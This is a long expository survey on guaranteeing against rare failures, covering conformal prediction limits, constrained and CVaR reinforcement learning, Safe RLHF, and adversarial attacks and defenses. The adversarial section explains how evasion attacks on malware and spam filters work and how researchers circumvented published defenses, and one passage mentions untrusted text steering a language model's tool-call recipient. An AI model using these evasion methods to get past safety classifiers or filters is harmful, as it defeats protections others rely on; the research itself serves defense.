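### Why no method can cover every case

The stronger property is conditional coverage, which requires the stated probability at each particular input:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x,

where C(X) is the prediction set. Vovk and, independently of any particular algorithm, Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible data distribution if no exact input ever has a positive probability of recurring. A patient's precise combination of age, weight and blood measurements is close to such an input. If the answer is a number, Vovk's result implies that the set must be infinitely large with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the answer is one of 1,000 labels and α is 10%, the set must contain at least 900 labels on average.

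Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof that uses the same mixture as Huber's contamination model. The proof starts with the true distribution P, any input x and any answer y, however absurd. It then constructs a second distribution that produces the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from P. Under this second distribution the answer at x is always y, so a method with conditional coverage must include y in its set for x with probability at least 1 − α. But a sample of n cases includes the added pair with probability at most nε, and ε can be as small as we like. The method therefore cannot use the data to tell the two distributions apart, and must include y with at least the same probability under P. This holds for every y, so every possible answer must have a probability of at least 1 − α of being in the set.

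The planted pair is close to a formal version of a black swan. It combines an input that has never occurred with an answer that nothing in the data suggests.

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage of 1 − α only within groups that make up at least a share δ of the population, but within every such group, however it is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to keep the overall error rate at or below αδ. Even if all the errors fall in one group of size δ, that group's error rate is then at most α. To cover 95% of every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population this way, a developer would need 99.5% coverage overall, which usually means much wider intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better than this one or a randomized variant of it.

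These theorems concern methods that must work for every distribution. If answers change smoothly with inputs, Lei and Wasserman's own method approaches conditional coverage as data accumulate. A good underlying model also makes coverage more even across inputs. But both depend on having enough similar cases to learn from, and there are few of these for rare inputs.

### Coverage for named groups

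If developers can name the groups they care about, they can calibrate a separate threshold for each. The same proof applies within each group. A group that makes up 2% of 1,000 calibration cases has about 20 cases, and at α = 10% its threshold is the 19th smallest of its 20 scores. With only 99 calibration cases in total, the group would have about two. Its threshold would have to be the third smallest of two scores, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set would have to include every possible answer.

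The groups can also be defined by the true label. For each candidate label, the method compares the new case only with calibration cases that have that label. A hospital could then guarantee that when a patient has a particular rare disease, the prediction set includes that disease at least 99% of the time. Vovk notes that developers can set different error rates for different categories, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Losing a real email, for example, usually does much more harm than letting spam through. Setting separate error rates directly gives severity some weight, provided that someone has named the severe category and collected examples of it.

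*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the idea to language models that act through software tools. Text from an untrusted source may influence the body of an email but should never determine its recipient. A guarantee for the whole tool call can hold even when the recipient field often fails, because most of the other fields are harmless. If a field makes up 2% of the total, a developer who controls only the overall error rate would have to hold it to 0.1% to keep errors in that field to 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of field removes the need for such a strict overall limit. In tests with six language models, separate thresholds kept each type within its error limit more consistently than the other methods did. The rarest types had too few examples to calibrate alone, so the method pools them.

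Groups can overlap. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) shows that the ordinary threshold is equivalent to a quantile regression with only a constant term. Adding terms for features such as age lets the threshold vary with them. Barber and colleagues found that the complexity of the collection of groups matters more than the number of groups. Coverage within each group of a simple collection is achievable with enough data. But once the inputs have more than about twice as many dimensions as there are examples, coverage within every sufficiently common neighborhood of similar inputs becomes as hard as coverage within all groups.

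### How many calibration cases a rare error needs

The threshold's position, ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, has to be no greater than n, or there is no calibration score to use. This requires α(n + 1) ≥ 1, and therefore

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

Guaranteeing an error rate of 10% takes at least 9 calibration cases, 1% takes 99, and one in a million takes 999,999. The 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers want would take 999,999,999. With fewer cases, conformal prediction can keep the guarantee only by including every possible answer in the set. To guarantee one in a million within a group that makes up 2% of cases, a developer would need about 50 million cases. At these minimums, the largest calibration score sets the threshold, so one unusual case can make every set enormous. A similar shortage of data underlies the rule of three, which limits what a test without failures can show about a failure rate.

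Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, try to get past this limit with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest calibration scores and extend it beyond the data. To be cautious, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold instead of the best estimate. In a study of river flow, their next-day intervals were finite and had better coverage than those from the ordinary method, which were either infinite or missed too often.

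This approach requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. The guarantee now holds only if the confidence interval is reliable, and the theory behind that interval is exact only in the limit of unlimited data and ever higher thresholds. The assumption is reasonable for rivers, where very large floods have much in common with large ones, but less obviously so for machine learning models, whose worst failures may have different causes from their moderate errors.

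### When new cases differ from calibration cases

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the proof of coverage no longer applies. If developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the score's input is in use than in calibration. The correction assumes that the relationship between inputs and answers has not changed. If developers do not know the ratio, they can estimate it from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate.

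Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. Suppose one kind of case makes up 2% of 1,000 calibration cases but half of all cases in use. Each of its 20 calibration examples then gets a weight of 25, and each of the other 980 gets a weight of about 0.51. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 78. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that is missing from the calibration data.

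For changes that nobody can describe so exactly, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) limits how much coverage can fall. In the form that *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the data as they are and the data with the new case and calibration case i swapped, and w̃ᵢ is the normalized weight that the developer gave case i in advance. The developer can give recent cases larger weights if the distribution is drifting. If every dᵢ is 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes a guarantee of about 85%, which may be acceptable. But the loss is the same however small α is. If every dᵢ is only 0.001, a 90% guarantee falls to about 89.9%, but when α is one in a million, the bound permits an error rate of about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the target.

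Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, corrects itself as answers come in. After each case it updates its working error rate by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next set, and a success raises it by 0.1 points. Over a long run the share of misses approaches 10%, even if an adversary chooses the data. This is a strong result, but it is an average over time. The method needs to learn the true answer after each prediction, and it reacts only after a miss, so it offers little protection against a failure that must not happen once. All the misses could also fall in the same crisis. *Reaching the Tail* (2026), which applies the method to economic forecasts, adds that a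 calibration set can look wide and still not reach the extreme that the test period produces.

### From misses to losses

Coverage treats every miss alike, so a set that omits a harmless rash counts the same as one that omits a heart attack. Conformal risk control replaces the miss with a loss, whose average it keeps below α. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) states the two main conditions: the loss must have an upper limit, and it must move in only one direction as the developer adjusts the threshold. The usual rule is to choose a threshold at which

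(n × average calibration loss + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. In effect, the rule assumes that the next case could be as bad as possible. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 and the developer wants an average loss of at most 0.1, this takes at least 9,999 calibration cases, even if none of them shows any loss. If losses have no upper limit, the rule gives no guarantee, just as Huber's worst case becomes infinite.

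Losses in the tail can be large even when the average loss is low, so several recent methods control a quantile of the loss or its CVaR. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on toxic text in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. They had the language model Llama 2 7B write 40 responses to each of 10,000 sampled prompts and filtered the responses with an automatic toxicity score. They used 60% of the prompts to find the most permissive cutoff that kept the CVaR of the "human" toxicity ratings below a target, then checked the result on the rest. All three versions of the method met their targets. The less the automatic score agreed with the ratings, the more responses the model had to generate before one passed.

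The experiment shows that a developer can target the worst outcomes without retraining a model, but even its strictest setting averaged over the worst 10% of prompts, which is not a very extreme tail. Another program produced the "human" ratings. The main theorem holds only as the number of calibration prompts grows without limit. Two of the versions have guarantees for finite samples, but they were more conservative and took more computation to run. None of the guarantees covers prompts from a different source than the calibration prompts.

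*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly and accounts for that control when training the model, but it also needs exchangeable data. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) removes that requirement by updating online. It acknowledges that tail control is inherently difficult because developers observe tail events least often.

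### Guarantees for language models

Many conformal methods for language models work by abstention, meaning the system declines to answer when the model's confidence score is below a calibrated threshold. The guarantee therefore affects whether the system answers each question, whereas a developer can publish a robustness score and ignore it.

A weak model has to abstain often to meet a strict error target. If it is wrong on 30% of inputs and the target is a 10% error rate among the answers it gives, it must abstain on at least (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 22%, of inputs, even if it withholds only wrong answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits this lower bound to Kotte's *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). Kotte also tested how often certification succeeds in practice, using 716 combinations of open-weight models, datasets and confidence scores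 on tasks such as classification and extracting names from text. For error targets stricter than 20%, the three statistical bounds compared certified only 51, 72 and 80 combinations.

The risk targets in this research are far higher than safety engineers want. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims from the output of models that describe images, set a target of 10% and formally guaranteed a risk of at most 17%. Measured risk stayed below 17% on every task, but stricter targets led to more abstention.

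With free text, researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. Different sentences can mean the same thing, so they often accept any response that follows from a reference answer or that a rater finds admissible. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that such criteria may accept incomplete or misleading responses. For example, a medical answer that passes every check on what it states but omits a warning the patient needed could still count as correct in the calibration data.

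## Simulation: reinforcement learning that limits risk

Conformal prediction treats each answer separately, but a delivery robot makes a series of choices, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Reinforcement learning trains such a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Actions earn rewards, and the return R is the total reward over one run, or episode, often with later rewards discounted. Standard training tries to maximize the expected return, E[R], which is again an average.

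Most of this research takes place in simulators, where a crash harms nobody. Researchers can set the probability of a danger and check how an agent handles it, but the agent only encounters dangers that someone programmed.

### Three ways to account for a rare disaster

Suppose a robot can take two routes. Route A always returns 10. Route B returns 12 in 99 episodes out of 100 and −100 in the other, when the robot falls down a flight of stairs. B's expected return is 10.88, so standard training teaches the robot to take B.

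Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximized the certain equivalent instead, which is the guaranteed return that a decision-maker would accept in place of the gamble. With exponential utility it is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)],

where a larger β > 0 means a stronger aversion to risk. At β = 0.01, route B is worth 9.96, slightly less than A. For small β the formula is close to the mean return minus β/2 times its variance, but that approximation values B at 10.26 and would choose the stairs. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, warn that criteria based on mean and variance underestimate rare catastrophes. They maximize CVaR, here the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 5%, it is −10.4 for B and 10 for A.

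Constrained reinforcement learning takes the harm out of the reward and records it as a separate cost C. The developer sets a limit d and looks for the policy π that solves

max_π E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference on constrained decision processes. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give practical reasons for keeping safety requirements separate from the reward. A developer who instead subtracts a penalty from the reward has to guess its size. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also reject risk measures on the return, such as CVaR, because these don't distinguish poor performance from danger.

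A further difficulty is that the 1% chance of a fall may be wrong. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, lets the probabilities of moving from one state to another vary within a set 𝒫 and solves

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} E_P[R].

This is distributionally robust optimization for a sequence of decisions. If the chance of a fall could be as high as 2%, route B's worst-case expected return is 9.76, and A wins. To find the best policy, the algorithm works backward from the last step. In each state s it picks the action a that achieves

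V_t(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} E_p[r(s, a, s′) + V_{t+1}(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and V is the worst-case value of continuing from there. The recursion requires "rectangularity", which means that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others. Iyengar acknowledges that this is not always appropriate. If a floor is either slippery everywhere or nowhere, a rectangular adversary can still make it slippery only where a fall would do the most damage, so the policy may be too cautious.

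Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that this protection can take little more computation than ordinary planning. One of their sets contains every distribution p with D(f‖p) ≤ b, where f is the observed frequency of each next state, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and b is the adversary's budget. Because the divergence is taken from f to p, the adversary can give moves that never occurred in the data a total probability of up to 1 − e^(−b), or about 4.9% when b = 0.05. But the adversary can only choose among states in the model, so the guarantee doesn't cover events that nobody represented as states.

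### How training enforces a limit

The usual way to train with a constraint is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on cost and adjusts it as training proceeds. It alternates two steps:

1. Change the policy to increase E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).
2. Change the price by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where Ĉ is the average cost in the latest batch of episodes and η is a step size.

The algorithm adjusts the Lagrange multiplier to meet the limit the developer chooses. With a limit of 25 and a step size of η = 0.01, a batch that averages 60 raises the multiplier by 0.35, and one that averages 20 lowers it by 0.05.

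The policy can break the limit while the price is still adjusting. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit by restricting how far each update can move. They proved that the expected cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where δ limits the size of the update, γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. That is a loose bound, and it still applies only to the expected cost.

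### A limit on the average

An agent that causes one unit of harm in every episode meets an average cost limit of one unit per episode. An agent that causes no harm in 999 episodes and 1,000 units in the next also meets it. On route B, if a fall has a cost of 100, the expected cost is 1, so the constraint E[C] ≤ 1 allows the robot to take the stairs. The constraint protects against frequent harm, but it protects against rare harm only when that harm is severe enough to raise the average above the limit.

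Such an average is also hard to measure during training. In a batch of 30 episodes, the agent with the one-in-1,000 disaster has a 97% chance of showing no cost, and the Lagrangian method then lowers the penalty for harm. In the other 3% of batches, the average cost jumps to at least 33, so the penalty rises sharply, then starts to fall again.

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), which extends *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014), gives training methods for two early alternatives, chance constraints and limits on the CVaR of cost. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level. It doesn't account for how far the cost exceeds that level, so the agent with the rare disaster would satisfy a rule that at most 1% of episodes may cost 10 or more. A CVaR limit does account for severity.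 Over its worst 1% of episodes, that agent averages a cost of 100, while the agent that always causes one unit of harm averages 1.

### Why CVaR training wastes most of its samples

To improve CVaR, Tamar and colleagues run N episodes, sort them by return and use only the worst αN. They then make the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below the α-quantile, which is the best return in the selected group. With 400 episodes and α = 1%, four episodes determine the update, and the other 396 only help locate the quantile. The estimate is therefore noisy, and a smaller α makes it noisier.

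Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, identified a worse problem, which they call blindness to success. In their maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path passes a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. A longer path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of these ranked among the worst 5%, so the algorithm learned nothing from them. In most batches, all the worst episodes had the same return of −32 because the agent had wandered until the steps ran out. Their returns therefore did not differ from the quantile, which made the update zero.

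If the worst 25% of episodes all have the same return and training uses only the worst 5% of each batch (α = 5%), the chance of getting a nonzero gradient at any point in a million updates of 400 episodes each is below one in ten million. Larger batches make that chance even smaller.

The remedy has two parts. First, training begins with α = 1, which is the ordinary average, and gradually lowers it to the target over the first 80% of training, so the algorithm learns from successful episodes early on. Second, a sampler learns which conditions lead to bad returns, such as expensive guards, and generates more of them, while importance weights correct for the oversampling. The agent needed both parts in the maze. It learned the short path when it had only the gradual schedule, and the sampler alone did not help it discover the long one.

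Greenberg and colleagues also trained a simulated car to follow an erratic driver who had a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of 20 decisions. At α = 1%, their method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Standard CVaR training, which optimizes only for the worst outcomes, did worse on CVaR than training that ignored risk.

The sampler needs control over the training conditions. In the driving task, the researchers gave the lead driver five actions, including hard braking. The sampler could make hard braking more common but could not add new actions. Researchers are still studying the inefficiency, and *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) again names the discarded episodes and vanishing updates as limitations of the standard method. It also notes that the best policy for CVaR generally depends on what has happened so far in the episode,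 whereas researchers often train simpler policies that depend only on the current state.

### What Safety Gym measured

In November 2019 the AI company OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for constrained reinforcement learning. In its announcement, OpenAI described the goal as agents that are safe even while learning, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Three kinds of robot had to reach places, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. Each episode had a new random layout and lasted 1,000 steps. The limit was an average of 25 steps with unsafe interactions per episode.

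Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on the 18 constrained tasks, with three training runs per task. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost. Each measure in the table is relative to PPO, which scores 1.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit after training | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
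| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the return. With the four-legged robot, they kept at most 5% of the return, although the unconstrained algorithms had taught the same robot to walk. Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded the limit on almost every task despite its theoretical guarantee, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors.

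Violations still occurred during learning, although the Lagrangian methods caused about a quarter as much harm per step as PPO. Training runs lasted 10 million steps for the simpler robots and 100 million for the four-legged one. A simple robot that stayed exactly at the limit throughout its run would still take 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues conclude that standard methods that neither model their surroundings nor reuse stored experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". Such events are acceptable in a simulator, but these methods fall well short of the car that learns without accidents.

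The benchmark ranked any agent that broke the safety limit below every agent that met it. But the limit applied to an average, so it did much less to penalize rare, very unsafe episodes. An agent could be unsafe at every step of one episode in 40 and safe in the rest, and still meet the limit with an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The score also did not record severity, since brushing against a vase counted the same as hitting a moving object.

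Later benchmarks added more kinds of tests. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym and is meant to make new algorithms and tasks easier to add. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics* introduces safe-control-gym, which covers robustness and transfer as well as constraints.

### The same constraint in language models

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model toward responses with high predicted reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) split this feedback in two, training a reward model to predict which responses people found more helpful and a cost model to predict which they found more harmful. The cost model also learned to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

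Dai and colleagues began with a strict requirement, that the cost C(y, x) be at most zero for every response y to every prompt x. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, they replaced it with a limit on the average,

E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0,

and enforced it with a Lagrangian multiplier. Here the average is even more forgiving than in Safety Gym, where costs are never negative. If d = 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 cancel out one with a cost of 9. A larger d demands a lower average but does not stop the cancellation.

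They applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the raters also found the model more helpful. Seven fixed weightings of helpfulness against harm, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance than the adjustable multiplier. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training data, covering some failures that the original prompts had missed.

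This is a large reduction in common harms. The remaining 2.45%, about one response in 41, was measured on prompts chosen largely to provoke harm, so it does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. It also does not reflect how severe the harms were. In the third round, the cost model gave the correct sign to about 86% of test responses, so the training signal was often wrong.

Several successors to Safe RLHF still constrain the average cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images, and adjusts the multiplier using a moving average of the cost, which a single terrible response barely affects. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of the changing multiplier.

 

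*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. It also describes two methods that replace the constraint on average cost. HC-RLHF (2025) offers a high-confidence safety guarantee, which addresses the risk that limited data make an unsafe model look safe. RAD (2026) compares whole distributions of cost. Usually, this means the new model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any level of cost. This takes the tail into account, but if the reference model sometimes produces catastrophic responses, the new one may too.

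A risk-averse form of RLHF would apply CVaR directly and train on the worst-scoring responses. It would face the sampling problem that Greenberg and colleagues describe, because at α = 1%, only five responses in a batch of 500 would be useful for training.

### Harms missing from the cost function

Some of Safety Gym's easier tasks contain a vase or a pillar that the robot can hit without penalty. A robot that smashes the vase in every episode can therefore have a perfect safety score. None of the methods above would correct this, because the average, the CVaR and the worst case of a penalty that is always zero are all zero. A constraint can even make an unpenalized harm more likely. If the shortest route around a penalized area runs through the vase, a higher penalty for entering the area pushes the robot toward the vase.

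Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behavior from the reward to the cost. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgments, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. Safe RLHF learns its cost function from human judgments. Its raters checked each response for 14 categories of harm, a much broader range than a few hand-written penalties would cover, but they could mark only the harms they recognized from the text.

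Another option is to require that the agent can always return to any state it has left. This would protect the vase without anyone having to list it. Ray and colleagues consider this a useful rule of thumb for some robots but inadequate in general, because it forbids beneficial irreversible actions along with harmful ones. It also permits any harm that leaves the agent able to go back.

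## Experiments: adversarial attacks and defenses

Attackers look for a system's mistakes on purpose, whereas a simulator produces dangers at random, at rates the researchers choose. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace research on such attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a simple filter while keeping the message readable. Spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones. From 2005 they put their text inside images, and once filters could detect text in images, spammers added noise to the images. Biggio and Roli argue that designers should simulate attacks before releasing a system instead of waiting for the next attack.

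*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) turned evasion into an optimization problem:

minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

Here g(x) is the classifier's score for how malicious x looks, x₀ is the attacker's original file, and d measures how far the attacker has changed it. The attacker uses the gradient of g to find the small changes that lower the score fastest. The score is unreliable far from the training data, so the attack includes a term that favors files resembling legitimate ones. In tests, the attack easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. An attacker who could not see the detector could train a substitute on similar data and attack that.

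Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify the image. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. Some of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks. In tests on digits, between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one network fooled another.

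Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds, although there seems to be one near almost every image. Research on them is therefore relevant to rare failures even when nobody is attacking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. If a powerful adversary searches for a failure and finds none, that is strong evidence that one won't occur by chance. The search doesn't require a list of dangerous inputs, but someone still has to decide which changes to the inputs to allow and what counts as a failure.

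### Adversarial training

The most successful defense is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who cite Wald as a forerunner, look for parameters that solve

min_θ E_{(x,y)}[ max_{δ ∈ S} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where S is the set of permitted changes. For images, S often allows a change of up to 8 steps in every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Training repeats three steps:

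1. Start from a random point within the permitted range around each training image.
2. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, pull the image back into the permitted range if it has left it, and repeat.
3. Update the model's parameters on the altered images, with their original labels.

Projected gradient descent, the search used in the second step, might miss a change to an image that raises the loss much more than the one it finds. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. Against their strongest attacks, their models were 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of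 small color photographs of ten kinds of object.

The objective averages the worst-case loss on each image. The adversary can pick the worst change to each image but cannot choose which images arrive, so rare kinds of image carry no more weight than in ordinary training. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) similarly describes the standard robustness score as an expectation, "not a worst case guarantee". The score also counts every mistake equally. To protect rare groups, a developer would need a second maximum, taken over groups, outside the average, as in group DRO.

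Adversarial training usually makes models somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared the ten most robust image models in each of several categories with models trained without a defense. The robust models were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the median undefended model. The gap has narrowed, but in the most recent year it was still more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 13 on ImageNet.

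### Defenses that failed against informed attackers

Most other defenses appeared effective only until someone attacked them knowing how they worked. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting and rejecting altered images, and evaded all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of the methods retrains the network with an extra category for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker did not know about it, but the same attack aimed at the retrained network succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

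The next group of defenses often worked by making gradients useless to an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine defenses accepted by the ICLR conference that year which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven relied on this effect, known as obfuscated gradients. For example, a defense might clean up each image with a step that has no usable gradient before passing it to the classifier. This stops an attacker who follows gradients, but the adversarial examples still exist.

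Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can run the cleaning step as usual but compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. If a defense makes random changes to the image, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues completely circumvented six of the seven defenses, leaving them with between 0% and 9% accuracy, and partially circumvented the other. Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the original claim.

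Researchers responded by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen defenses they took from leading conferences, even though almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks. Most of the defenses added no robustness. The new attacks used well-known tools and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Many of the original researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

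These counts don't estimate how often published defenses fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen to illustrate different ideas, although they did not drop any after seeing the results. The pattern is still relevant to the charge that machine learning neglects the worst case, because many researchers were studying it but the high scores they reported were wrong. An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack may lower that bound. A few thousand random test cases, by contrast, give a reliable estimate of average accuracy.

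### Rules for testing a defense

Carlini and colleagues set out rules to prevent such mistakes. A paper should state a threat model precise enough that an experiment could refute its claims. It should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a principle that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers newly drawn for each input, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out from the system's outputs. Researchers who propose a defense should try as hard as they can to defeat it. Attackers should also keep to the stated limits, because if a defense is said to resist changes up to a certain size, only a successful attack within that size refutes the claim.

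Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access, which should be impossible if both attacks work properly. Another is that the model still classifies some images correctly even when the attacker can change them without limit. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the five signs do not cover every form of obfuscated gradients. Their absence therefore does not prove that a defense is sound, although researchers had begun to treat it as proof.

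Good testing still depends on skilled people who want to break the defense. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needed a different one. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested that conclusion with a benchmark in which language models try to break published image defenses without help. Leaderboards such as RobustBench instead rank image models by accuracy under a standard set of attacks.

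### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

A proof that no permitted change can alter a prediction would end the contest between attackers and defenders, at least for those changes. Exact methods of proof do not work on large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by building a new classifier out of the old one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe it in roughly these steps:

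1. Make many copies of an image and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network, and output the most common class.
3. Calculate a cautious lower estimate, p, of the probability that a noisy copy falls in that class.

If p is above one half, the output cannot change for any alteration smaller than the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so R is about 1.16. The radius measures the total change as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to all pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 30 steps out of 255 in each of 100 pixel values, or about 9 steps in each of 1,000.

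To see why this works, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. When an attacker alters the image, the whole cloud shifts. Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that puts 99% of the original cloud in the top class and asked which of them loses the most after the shift. It is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and for it the top class keeps a share of

Φ(2.326 − ‖δ‖/σ),

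where ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration. An alteration of 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the cloud in the top class. At 1.16 the share could fall to 50%, and another class could win. Since no classifier can do worse than this one, the proof requires no knowledge of how the network works. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible from this information alone.

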